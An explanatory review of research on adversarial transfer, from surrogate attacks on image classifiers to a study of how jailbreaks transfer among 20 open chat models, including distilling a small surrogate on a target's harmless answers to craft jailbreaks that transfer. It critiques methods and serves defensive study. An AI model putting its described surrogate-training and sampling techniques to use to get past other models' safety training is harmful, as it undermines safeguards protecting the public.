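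A simple example shows how an ensemble could help. Suppose every network's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and that the shared part and all the private parts are at right angles to one another. Any two gradients then have a cosine of 1/10. Averaging four gradients leaves the shared part unchanged but halves the length of the private part, because the private parts point in different directions. The cosine between this average and a fifth network's gradient is 1/(√3.25 × √10), or about 0.18, which is 75% higher than before even though the attacker has learned nothing about the fifth network.

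Liu and colleagues also measured the actual cosines, and the results fit the gradient account poorly. The gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, with cosines close to zero, yet most attacks transferred when any wrong label would do. The formula can partly explain this. If the cosine is 0.05, the attacker needs a step twenty times longer to get the same rise in loss as with full access, but that step may still be small enough if the target is very sensitive. In these experiments, changes of under 2 brightness levels were enough to fool the network they were made on but didn't transfer well, while changes of about 23 levels transferred well. Over such distances, though, a straight line approximates the loss poorly. Liu and colleagues plotted where each network stopped labelling one photograph correctly, and the boundaries lay close together even though the gradients at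 the photograph pointed in different directions.

### Half-trained surrogates

Miller and Vosoughi found that an image classifier can be a better surrogate when its training stops early, and smoothness helps explain why. They trained five types of network for 90 passes over the pictures. In a test between two networks of the same type, the best surrogates came from between the 20th and 40th passes. These surrogates worked well against almost every stage of the other network's training, so their advantage didn't come from matching a half-trained target.

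Attacks made on the best half-trained ResNet18 cut the accuracy of four of the five fully trained targets to below 3%, while attacks made on the fully trained ResNet18 cut it only to between 15.6% and 18.8%. Attackers can work out when to stop training by testing the attacks on other models of their own.

Miller and Vosoughi examined two possible causes: gradient similarity and the curvature of the surrogate's loss, a measure of how abruptly its slope changes. Similarity to the target's gradients rose sharply after the 30th pass, about when transfer improved. In many cases it then stayed high while transfer got worse again, so it can't be the whole explanation. Curvature was lowest at the best stopping point for every type of network except MobileNetV2, which also benefited least from stopping early. A statistical model that combined similarity and curvature, adjusted for surrogate type,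 accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. This is a correlation across training stages of a few networks, but it agrees with what Demontis and colleagues found for simpler classifiers, that a good surrogate has gradients roughly aligned with the target's and a loss without too many peaks.

### Surrogates trained to resist attack

Adversarial training is a defense in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. The resulting model relies less on fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trace transfer to those features, which suggests that such a model would make a poor surrogate.

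A small amount of adversarial training has the opposite effect. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used surrogates from a series of ResNet50 networks that had learned to resist changes of different sizes. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs from different categories, picked a random wrong label for each, and counted how often the target gave that label. The table shows results for four of their targets, and the numbers in the headings are the sizes of change each surrogate had learned to resist. ViT and CLIP are transformers, a design very different from ResNet50's, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions instead of sorting them into categories.

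| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Slightly robust surrogate (0.1) | More robust surrogate (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks transferred less successfully when the surrogate was made still more robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so attacks made on it do not alter those features. To test this, they altered one picture until the surrogate's internal activations resembled those for another picture, then measured whether the target's activations also became similar. With VGG16 as the target, the average cosine similarity between its activations for the two pictures was 0.333 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.528 for a slightly robust one and 0.333 for the most robust.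 All the surrogates shared one design, so transfer might peak at a different level of robustness with other designs.

This experiment also casts doubt on Ilyas and colleagues' expectation that any two ordinary models would learn similar fragile features. Springer and colleagues found that most ordinary networks had little influence on each other's activations, and concluded that attacks between them may depend on a few especially vulnerable features. That would fit Liu and colleagues' results, because a few shared features might be enough to make a model give a wrong label, but not enough to make it give the label the attacker chose.

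Awad and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained ("robust") surrogates across more designs. They made attacks on four small networks and tried them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and a robust version of each network. Any wrong label counted as success. With ordinary surrogates, ordinary targets still labelled 32.88% of the attacked images correctly, and robust targets 48.09%. With robust surrogates, those figures fell to 26.58% and 13.16%, a drop of about six percentage points for ordinary targets and 35 for robust ones.

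Some of the robust targets' errors would have happened without any attack, since accuracy on unaltered pictures ranged from 50% to 72% across the 36 robust models in the study. But attacks from ordinary and robust surrogates were tested on the same targets, so these errors can't explain the difference in how well their attacks transferred. Awad and colleagues think that robust models share a reliance on meaningful parts of a picture. In one example, a robust network's decision depended on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary version of the network relied more on feather texture and background. A few such pictures aren't enough to establish the idea. If it is right, developers who all use the same defense may be making it easier for an attack on one of their models to work on the others.

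### What changes when the input is text

Demontis and colleagues ran one experiment on inputs that, like words, can't change by tiny amounts. They attacked programs that detect malicious Android apps from 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features per app but remove none, so that the app would still do its damage. As with the digits, simpler surrogates worked better, and better-aligned gradients went with better transfer. Random forests were much harder to fool than they had been with the digits, because an attack that changes only a few features is unlikely to affect every tree. So the gradient explanation doesn't depend on changes being too small to see.

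In text, gradients can help identify which word to change, but they predict the effect of the change less reliably. A language model first turns each token into a vector. Swapping a token with vector e for one with vector e′ changes the surrogate's loss by about (e′ − e) · ĝ. This estimate can be badly wrong because the two vectors aren't close together, so an automated search has to run the surrogate on the promising replacements to measure their actual effect. Such a search can also end on a string that exploits some peculiarity of the surrogate, as a climb on a jagged loss can.

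Many jailbreaks are not found by gradient search. A role-play prompt, for example, is written in whole sentences and isn't a small change to an original input. If it works on two models, that is presumably because both respond similarly to its meaning, which is very different from a faint texture in a photograph. The results with robust surrogates suggest that meaningful jailbreaks might transfer more widely than strings found by gradient search, but none of these image experiments tests that.

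It is also unclear which image results are the right comparison for jailbreaks. A jailbreak has to produce a useful answer to a particular request, which is more demanding than causing any error at all. But many different texts would count as a useful answer, so a jailbreak is less demanding than making an image classifier output one chosen label. Liu and colleagues' results for any wrong label and for a chosen label differ so much that neither gives a useful forecast for chat models.

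The angle between two chat models' gradients may be undefined. Image classifiers given the same photograph receive the same pixels, so their gradients have the same coordinates. But chat models often divide text into different tokens, and each model has its own token vectors, whose coordinates don't correspond to another model's. Unless two models share those vectors, researchers have to compare the models another way, such as by checking whether both treat the same prompts as similar.

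## Do jailbreaks transfer more between models that represent text alike?

Angell and colleagues checked which prompts each of 20 chat models represents in similar ways, then tested whether the models with the most similar results also tended to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They reasoned that a jailbreak probably exploits a flaw in how a model represents a prompt, so models that represent prompts alike should share many flaws.

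In this part of their work, they ran the same known jailbreaks on all the finished models, with no further training, and looked for a pattern. They later tried to produce that pattern deliberately by training surrogates.

### Two million answers

All 20 models have public weights and have had safety training. Seven belong to Meta's Llama family, seven to Google's Gemma family and six to Alibaba's Qwen family. They range from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

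The jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 ways of disguising or reframing a request to 313 harmful requests, which makes 10,329 prompts. Each of the 20 models answered every prompt ten times, for just over two million answers in total. A jailbreak counted as transferring if it worked on one model and also on a second. Nobody had developed the prompts on one of these models to attack another, so the study differs somewhat from the case of an attacker who searches for new jailbreaks on a surrogate.

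To score the answers, Angell and colleagues used the benchmark's own judge, which consists of a set of instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The judge received the original request, without the jailbreak, and the answer. It returned a score from 0, for an answer that was safe or irrelevant, to 1, for one that fully helped with the harmful request. Angell and colleagues combined the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ in two ways:

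jailbreak strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

jailbreak success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀.

A jailbreak that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of only 0.09 but a success of 0.9. One that scores 0.6 every time has a strength and a success of 0.6. The first usually fails, but an attacker who can ask ten times may well prefer it. The researchers used strength to measure how well a jailbreak worked on the source model. They counted it as working on the target if its success there was at least 0.5, so one answer in ten scoring that high was enough.

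### Why one answer isn't enough

Researchers often test a jailbreak by collecting a single answer. That would have been enough for most prompts in this study, because all ten answers got the same score. But for about a quarter of the prompts, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.75 or more, and for nearly one in five, at least one answer scored 0 and another scored 1.

If a jailbreak works on one answer in five, a test that collects a single answer will miss it 80% of the time, and a test that collects ten will miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it works on one answer in 100, ten answers will still miss it 90% of the time. A jailbreak's measured success depends on how many answers the researchers collect, and some prompts that "failed" on a target would have worked with more attempts. In a recorded seminar about the study, Angell (2026) said that ten answers were "nowhere near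 enough". He described later work that collected 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests without a jailbreak. Some requests got a harmful answer only about once in 1,000 attempts, or once in 10,000.

The choice of judge also affects the results. The crudest method searches an answer for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer is useless. That would distort a comparison between models, because two small models confused by the same cipher would seem to share a weakness. The StrongREJECT judge should largely avoid this problem because it scores how much the answer helps with the original request.

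Still, a single automated judge scored all 20 models. Any random mistakes it made would have made a relation between the models harder to see. Consistent mistakes could have made the models look more alike than they were. For example, if the judge always overrated answers to a particular request, that request would seem to succeed on every model.

### Comparing models by their nearest neighbours

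A chat model processes text through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. Angell and colleagues used the vector for the prompt's last token, taken from a layer about four fifths of the way through the model. At that point the model has taken in the whole prompt but hasn't produced any of its answer.

Like gradients, these vectors don't share coordinates across models. Their lengths often differ too, from 2,048 numbers in the smallest Llama model to 8,192 in the largest ones. Within a single model, though, the distance between two prompts' vectors is meaningful, because the model treats prompts with nearby vectors as similar in some way.

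For each model, the researchers linked every prompt to its nearest neighbours, meaning the prompts whose vectors were closest to its own. They then compared the links of two models:

similarity = number of links found in both models / number of links found in either model.

Here is a case with four prompts and one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
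|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Grammar question | Request for a poem | Request for a poem |
| Request for a poem | Grammar question | Bread recipe |

Each model has four links. The first three are the same in both models and the last differs, so there are five distinct links. Three of the five are shared, which gives a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6.

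The real comparison used 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with 100 neighbours each, or a million links per model. If two models share a fraction s of their links, their similarity is s/(2 − s). At a similarity of 0.5, the models share about 67 of a typical prompt's 100 neighbours, and at 0.15 they share about 26. If the neighbours were random, two models would share about one, for a similarity of 0.005. Angell and colleagues' plot covers similarities from about 0.15 to 0.6, so even the least similar models shared many more neighbours than they would by chance.

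The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so it stays the same if all of one model's vectors are rotated or doubled in length. It also works for models that divide text into different tokens. But it requires access to both models' representations, so an attacker can't calculate it for a closed target, just as they can't calculate the cosine between the target's gradient and a surrogate's.

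The researchers tried several layers and chose the one four-fifths of the way through the model because it predicted transfer best. They used the same results to choose the layer and to test the prediction, so the relation probably looks somewhat stronger than it would with a new set of models.

They used harmless prompts so that the measure wouldn't simply reflect both models refusing the same requests. At the seminar, an audience member objected that safety training might barely change how a model represents harmless prompts, so the models before and after training would count as very similar even though only one refuses harmful requests. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a case, but replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the objection. All 20 models had been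 through safety training, so the study can't show how well the measure would work for a pair in which one model hadn't.

### Predicting which jailbreaks will work

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted whether it would work on the target. They used the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that strength on the source separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that it predicts no better than chance.

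For example, suppose four jailbreaks have strengths of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on the source, and only the first and third work on the target. Matching each one that worked with each one that failed gives four pairs. The one that worked was stronger on the source in three of them and weaker in the other (0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the AUROC with each model in turn as the source and the other as the target, and took the average.

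A high AUROC doesn't mean that many jailbreaks transfer. If 2,000 of the prompts work on the source and only ten work on a well-defended target, and those ten are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is a perfect 1, even though 99.5% of the jailbreaks that worked on the source failed on the target. When Angell and colleagues write that a pair of models has low transferability, they mean that a jailbreak's strength on one model doesn't predict its success on the other well. In the seminar, Angell said the jailbreaks' success rate was "pretty low".

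### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

In this group of models, every highly similar pair had a high AUROC, meaning that transfer between the two was predictable. Less similar pairs varied, and some also had high AUROCs. Angell called the overall correlation loose.

It makes sense that jailbreaks sometimes transfer between models that represent text differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, in a simple mathematical setting, that two networks can give the same output for every input while using different representations. Any input that fools one of these networks must also fool the other, even though a prompt's nearest neighbours could differ between them. If a layer in one network stretches its vectors along one direction, this may change which prompts are closest together, and the next layer can undo the stretch before it affects the output.

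The same work describes attacks that alter a model's internal vectors instead of its input. These jailbroke the language models they were made on but did not transfer to others. Among models that take images as well as text, such attacks did transfer if the models' internal geometries were aligned closely enough. This is separate evidence that similar representations matter, but it comes from attacks that act on the representations themselves. A jailbreak prompt is ordinary text that any chat model can take as input, so it may need less alignment to transfer.

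The evidence for a correlation is also weaker than the number of pairs suggests. Angell and colleagues count 380 pairs by choosing a source and then a different target from 20 models (20 × 19). But similarity and the averaged AUROC are both the same in either direction, so only 190 pairs are distinct. These pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in 19 of them, so one unusual model could shift a tenth of the points on the plot.

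Some of the models belong to the same family, which complicates the comparison. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are within a family and 133 are across families. According to Angell, the cross-family pairs were less similar, which he had expected because models in a family may have trained on the same data or learned from one another. Models in a family may also have had similar safety training. If so, they could share jailbreaks because their developers taught them to refuse in the same way, and their similar representations would be a sign of their common origin. Using only the 133 cross-family pairs would give a fairer test, especially if the researchers also checked how often randomly shuffling the models' names produced an equally strong relation between similarity and transfer.

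When Angell and colleagues looked only at models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relation between similarity and AUROC was much tighter. They take this as a sign that the relation strengthens with model size. However, only six of their models are that large: three Llama models with 70 billion parameters each, two Qwen models and one Gemma model. These form 15 distinct pairs, four of which join models from the same family. If those four were the most similar pairs and had the highest AUROCs, they could account for much of the pattern.

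Differences in ability might explain it too. A small model can fail to give a harmful answer because it didn't understand a disguised request, which has little to do with its safety training. Large models should misunderstand such requests less often, so less random variation would hide any relation. Similar ability could also produce part of the correlation among all 20 models, if equally capable models tend to organise prompts similarly and can decode the same ciphers.

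Angell acknowledged in the seminar that similarity might be a proxy for some other factor that affects transfer. He therefore ran the training experiments, which change a model's similarity to the target instead of comparing models that already differ in many ways.

### Personas and ciphers

Persona-style jailbreaks put the request in a fictional scene or give a respectable reason for it, such as research or education. Ciphers change the text of the request, for instance by encoding it or removing its vowels.

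In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, as published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. They think that natural-language jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on a particular model's quirks. Angell added in the seminar that strings found by automated search also transferred less well than personas, and less well than the research that introduced them had reported.

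This fits the earlier results with robust image classifiers. Knowing which jailbreaks transfer is also useful, whatever the cause. A provider has more reason to test a persona prompt that works on someone else's model than a cipher that works there.

The explanation is less certain, because the types also differ in how often they work. If each persona prompt worked on a random half of all models, and each cipher on a random 5%, then half of the persona prompts that worked on a source would also work on a given target, compared with 5% of the ciphers. Personas would transfer ten times as often even if the models had nothing in common. To show that shared representations are responsible, researchers need to compare how often a jailbreak works on the target when it has worked on the source and when it hasn't.

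For a cipher to work, a safety-trained model has to decode the request, fail to refuse it and then give a useful answer. Many attempts probably fail at the decoding stage, which would explain why ciphers work less often. In one example from the seminar, a model received a request for malicious software with the vowels removed. It did not refuse, but it only partly understood the request and explained an ordinary tool for logging in to another computer. The StrongREJECT judge would be right to give this a low score. But the jailbreak failed because the model couldn't make out the request, so the failure isn't evidence about whether other models share its weaknesses.

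Persona prompts don't all transfer well, either. Angell described a well-known role-play prompt that worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models but was not very strong on the rest. Its average strength on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost 0.9. As he remembered it, the prompt also worked on the second generation of Gemma models, which come from a different family. Neither a single similarity score for each pair of models nor an AUROC that pools all 33 types of jailbreak can capture this pattern.

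Angell suspects that different jailbreaks exploit different vulnerabilities. He thinks strings found by automated search suppress the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, while persona prompts set its training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) gives some evidence that the types have more in common. In its experiments, a pattern in a model's internal activations, extracted from one class of jailbreaks, could be used to make jailbreaks from very different classes less effective. Effective jailbreaks also noticeably weakened the model's internal representation of a prompt as harmful. If ciphers and personas both do this, the difference in how often they transfer may come mostly from how often a model can work out what a cipher is asking for.

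## Does training a surrogate on harmless answers make attacks transfer better?

Models with similar representations tended to share jailbreaks, but that may have been because the models had common origins. To test more directly whether similarity itself mattered, Angell and colleagues paired models from different families, trained one model in each pair on the other's answers to harmless questions, and checked whether jailbreaks then transferred better.

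Measured transfer improved in all three pairs tested. But the training could also have changed how readily the surrogate refused requests, and that can raise measured transfer even if the two models have become no more alike.

### Three surrogates

In each pair, the surrogate was smaller than the target. Angell said in the seminar that this would always be the case for someone attacking a closed frontier model.

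| Target | Surrogate | Rise in similarity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |

The targets were open models, but the researchers collected only text from them for training, as an attacker would from a closed model. Each target answered the 52,000 harmless instructions in Alpaca, which also supplied the prompts for measuring similarity. The two models in a pair divide text into different tokens, so the researchers split each answer into the surrogate's tokens and fine-tuned the surrogate to predict them in order. They didn't use the target's token probabilities, and they needed its internal vectors only to measure similarity.

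Training made one pass (an epoch) through the data and adjusted all of the surrogate's weights. It isn't clear how much data the method needs. In the seminar, Angell described a training set about a tenth as large, with roughly 5,000 harmless answers. He may have misremembered, or a later version of the experiment may have used fewer. The difference matters to an attacker because the larger set takes about ten times as many queries.

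### The refusals in the training data

Angell and colleagues call their method "benign-only distillation". The name refers to the harmless prompts they gave the target, but the surrogate's training data also included refusals of harmful requests. Before training, the researchers gave the surrogate 512 harmful instructions from AdvBench, another public collection, and recorded ten of its refusals for each. They mixed these 5,120 refusals with the target's 52,000 answers, so these made up about 9% of the training examples.

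An attacker could also train the surrogate on refusals without querying the target, because the surrogate writes them itself. But the refusals make the experiment harder to interpret, because the surrogate learned from both them and the target's harmless answers.

The researchers included them because fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training, even when the new data are harmless. They cite several earlier works on this, including *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). This probably happens because every harmless example shows the model complying, so training on 52,000 answered requests does nothing to encourage it to keep refusing.

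When someone at the seminar asked what happened when the surrogate trained on the harmless answers alone, Angell replied, "You completely break the safety training." That would make the surrogate useless for finding attacks that transfer. If it refused nothing, a plain harmful request would work on it as well as any jailbreak, so the attacker couldn't learn which prompts would get past a model that does refuse.

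Adding refusals doesn't always prevent the damage. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to make three open models safer by training them on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, using about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in many languages. On a separate multilingual test, jailbreaks then succeeded more often against all three models, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Nuanced refusals of borderline requests seem to have been the main cause. When the researchers removed these from the training data, the decline in safety shrank or reversed.

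Unlike in the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues took their refusals from another model, used jailbreaks instead of plain harmful requests, and trained only a small number of added weights, so their result doesn't show that the other experiment's surrogates became less safe. Their result does show that training on refusals can make a model refuse either more or less readily, and that you can't tell which without measuring.

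### More neighbours in common

In the largest pair, the similarity between the surrogate and the target rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on the nearest-neighbour measure used for the 20 models. They shared about 44 of a typical prompt's 100 neighbours before training and about 59 afterwards.

That is a substantial change, since Angell and colleagues had rarely seen a similarity above 0.5 between any two of their models, even models from the same family. In all three pairs, similarity jumped early in training and levelled off well before the end of the epoch.

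This measurement may be flawed. The 10,000 prompts the researchers had used to measure similarity are among the 52,000 on which they trained the surrogates. If they kept the same prompts here, they were partly measuring how the surrogate represents its own training material, which it might have learned to treat as the target does without changing much on other prompts. The early jump makes this less worrying, because each prompt came up only once during the epoch. If the order was shuffled, the surrogate hadn't yet seen most of the 10,000 when its similarity to the target rose. Still, prompts from another collection would give a better measurement.

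It is also possible that the surrogate moved towards chat models in general rather than its target in particular. Any model trained for an epoch on competent answers to everyday questions might come to represent those questions in a more standard way. Angell and colleagues could check this with models they already have, by measuring whether the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers also became more similar to the Llama models, whose answers it had never seen. If so, much of the 0.14 rise has little to do with Gemma.

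Training a surrogate on answers from a target in the same model family had almost no effect on how similar the two were. Angell and colleagues give the example of a 3-billion-parameter Llama surrogate and an 8-billion-parameter Llama target. They take the result as a sign that a model's capacity limits how far training can align it with another. They also say it is to be expected, because models in a family often already share much of their training.

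This within-family training could have helped test whether jailbreaks transfer better because the models' representations are more similar. It exposes the surrogate to the target's answers, and perhaps to the same refusals, without making the two models' representations more alike. If jailbreaks still transferred better afterwards, something other than similarity would have to be responsible. Angell and colleagues report the training's effect on similarity but not on transfer.

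### Old jailbreaks and new ones

For the transfer tests, the researchers replaced the AUROC with a score closer to what an attacker cares about. They chose a threshold τ between 0.5 and 0.9, kept the N prompts whose strength on the surrogate was at least τ, and averaged the success of those prompts on the target:

transfer score = (1/N) × (sum of the N prompts' success on the target).

As before, strength is the mean judge score over a prompt's ten answers, and success is the highest. The transfer score isn't quite the percentage of jailbreaks that work, because a score of 0.3 could mean that three prompts in ten worked perfectly and the rest failed, or that every prompt got at best a mediocre answer from the target.

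The first test used the same 10,329 ready-made prompts as the comparison of 20 models. After training, the transfer score was higher for all three pairs at every threshold, and the gains were clearest at the higher thresholds. Angell called these gains "a little bit marginal" in the seminar, although they were larger for the largest pair.

In the second test, they made new attacks with an automated search that used white-box access to the surrogate. For each of the 313 harmful requests, they ran the search on both the original and trained surrogates, then tried the resulting attacks on the target. The search had a fixed budget and sometimes found nothing that worked even on the surrogate, so they again counted only attacks above a threshold. The attacks made on the trained surrogate transferred better in every comparison. According to Angell, the improvement was marginal for the smallest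 pair, but rose to almost 50% and then higher as the models got larger. These increases are relative, so the original transfer rates could have been low.

The second test is closer to the attack that would worry a provider, because a provider can test public, ready-made jailbreaks on its own model. The new attacks, which exploit the surrogate directly, seem to have gained more than the ready-made ones, which gives the theory some support.

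The apparent effect of size is harder to interpret. An audience member pointed out that the target and the surrogate both got larger from pair to pair, and asked which of them mattered. Angell thought it was probably the surrogate. Three pairs are too few to tell, since the largest pair also used a different combination of model families from the other two and had the largest rise in similarity.

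The researchers made the new attacks on the "best checkpoint" of each training run, a copy of the surrogate saved during training, but they don't say what made it the best. If they chose the copy with the highest transfer, the comparison favours the trained surrogate. If there were ten copies and training had no effect on transfer, so that the measured scores differed only by luck, the best of the ten would still beat the original surrogate ten times out of eleven. The bias would be smaller if they chose the copy using the ready-made jailbreaks and then tested it with new ones.

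A real attacker couldn't choose that way without sending jailbreaks to the target, which the method is meant to avoid. They couldn't choose by similarity either, because measuring it requires the target's internal vectors. They could use the training loss, or test the attacks on other models of their own, as Miller and Vosoughi suggest for image classifiers.

### How a stricter surrogate raises the score

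In the test with ready-made jailbreaks, training changed the surrogate but not the prompts or the target. A prompt that failed on the target before training will still fail afterwards, apart from chance variation in sampling ten answers. So the transfer score can rise only because a different set of prompts now passes the threshold on the surrogate. Angell and colleagues write that jailbreaks made for the surrogate "become more effective" on the target, which can be true of attacks newly made for the surrogate but not of these ready-made prompts.

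Better prompt selection would still help an attacker who has 10,000 old jailbreaks and wants to know which few to send. The attacker will choose better with a surrogate that behaves more like the target, but the selection can also appear to improve when the surrogate has only become stricter.

In an invented example with four jailbreaks, training lowers each one's strength on the surrogate by 0.2, and the surrogate learns nothing about the target.

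| Jailbreak | Strength on surrogate before training | Strength on surrogate after training | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all four jailbreaks count before training, and the transfer score is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.0)/4 = 0.45. After training, only A and B count, and the score rises by a third to (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60. But the surrogate ranks the jailbreaks in the same order as before, still wrongly placing B above C, so the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, stays at 0.75. The attacker is worse off in one respect, because the stricter surrogate now rules out C, which works on the target.

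Making the surrogate stricter by 0.2 has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Either change tends to raise the score if a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicts its success on the target at all, as it did for most pairs in the comparison of 20 models. A more lenient surrogate would let weak prompts pass the threshold and lower the average, which could hide a real gain in likeness to the target.

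The new attacks have a milder form of the same problem. Their prompts do change, so they can become more effective on the target. But the researchers still counted only the attacks that worked on the surrogate, and some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose 100 attacks on mild requests and 100 on serious ones work on the original surrogate, and their average success on the target is 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. The transfer score is 0.25. If the trained surrogate resists most attacks on serious requests, so that all 100 of the mild ones count but only 25 of the serious ones, the score becomes (100 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.1)/125 = 0.34, a 36% increase, even though neither kind of attack transfers any better.

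Whether this happened depends on whether the surrogates became stricter. The 5,120 refusals make it plausible, and in one case it certainly did happen.

### A jailbreak that stopped working

The role-play prompt that worked well on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was much weaker on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Angell reported that after Qwen trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse this jailbreak too, and the prompt's average strength across the 313 requests fell sharply. He found this more interesting than the rise in transfer, because the target's answers contained no safety training.

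It also shows how the transfer score could have risen. Before training, most of the 313 prompts that used this role-play were strong on the surrogate and presumably failed on the target, which lowered the score. Once the surrogate refused them, they no longer counted. Suppose 1,000 prompts had passed the threshold, 300 of them used this role-play and always failed on Llama, and the other 700 had an average success of 0.5. The score would have been 0.35. Removing those 300 would raise it to 0.50, even if nothing else changed.

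The surrogate could really have become more like the target, since the two now agree about this jailbreak. But the agreement could also be a coincidence, because the refusals make the surrogate more likely to refuse and Llama happens to refuse this prompt.

An audience member asked whether training had passed on a strength of Llama's, in which case a target without that strength would not have had the same effect, or whether the extra fine-tuning had helped regardless of whose answers were in it. Angell said that he would not separate those two possibilities and doubted that there was enough evidence to do so. He hypothesizes that bringing two models' representations closer carries over safety in some cases and vulnerability in others.

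That hypothesis could be tested on the largest pair, in which the target is a Gemma 2 model and the surrogate is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. As Angell remembered it, the Gemma 2 models are also vulnerable to this role-play prompt. If a surrogate inherits its target's strengths and weaknesses, training on Gemma's answers should leave the Qwen model at least as vulnerable to the prompt as before. If the refusals are responsible, it should become more resistant, as the smaller Qwen model did. Angell said the safety improvement had occurred with this one jailbreak, and he warned against drawing any "wild conclusions" from it.

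### Separating the explanations

The most informative control would be to train the surrogate on answers from a model other than the target. Researchers would make two copies of the same surrogate, train one on model A's answers and the other on model B's, and give both the same refusals. They would then test jailbreaks from each copy on both A and B. If training works by making the surrogate resemble its target, each model should be more vulnerable to jailbreaks from the copy trained on its answers. If both copies improve equally against both models, it doesn't matter whose answers they learned from.

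More simply, researchers could train the surrogate on its own answers to the 52,000 instructions, together with the refusals. Any gain in transfer would then have to come from the refusals or from fine-tuning itself, because none of the training data would come from the target. Researchers could also keep the target's answers the same and vary the number of refusals. If the transfer score rose with the number of refusals, strictness would be the likely explanation.

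For the new attacks, researchers could deal with the changing set of prompts by fixing the set in advance. They could average over all 313 requests, including those for which the search failed on the surrogate, and compare the attacks made before and after training request by request. A fixed set can't work for the ready-made jailbreaks, because their success on the target never changes and the score would stay the same however training changed the surrogate. For these, researchers could fix the number of prompts instead, for example by taking the 500 strongest on the surrogate before training and the 500 strongest afterwards. In the invented example, the top two jailbreaks are A and B both times, so the score wouldn't change.

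Angell and colleagues could also calculate the AUROC before and after training, since they already have the answers they would need. A rise would be good evidence that the surrogate had become better at predicting the target, although a very strict surrogate might give so many prompts a strength of exactly zero that the ties would distort the AUROC.

Similarity levelled off early in training, while Angell and colleagues describe transfer as rising throughout, and they acknowledge that the two sets of curves don't match closely. They think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That may be right, but the mismatch is also what one would expect if some other effect of training, such as growing strictness, kept raising the transfer score after similarity stopped increasing.

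The 2025 paper reports none of these controls for transfer, and its within-family comparison covers only similarity. The abstract of the version published at ICLR doesn't mention them either, though an abstract has little room for them. Angell presented the work in February 2026, after ICLR had accepted it, and his answer about the role-play prompt suggests he knew of no experiment that settled whether the target's answers had made the difference. Such an experiment wouldn't take much computing time, since all the work in the 2025 paper, including the two million answers from 20 models, took less than two weeks on one server with eight graphics processors.

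### "Causally" or "systematically"

In the abstract of the ICLR version on the conference's website, Angell and colleagues write that deliberately increasing similarity through distillation "causally increases transfer". The sentence is the same in the copy held by ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, except that "systematically" replaces "causally".

The second wording fits the evidence better. The researchers intervened by training the surrogates, and the transfer score rose, so it's reasonable to say that the training as a whole caused the rise. The first abstract makes the narrower claim that the increase in similarity caused it, but the training also exposed the surrogate to thousands of refusals and changed its response to at least one jailbreak.

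Even the claim that training "systematically" raises transfer rests on three pairs of models. If training were equally likely to raise or lower transfer in any pair, all three would rise by chance one time in eight. The results at different thresholds add less than they seem to, because every prompt that passes a threshold of 0.9 also passes one of 0.5. The new attacks are better evidence, but they come from the same three pairs.

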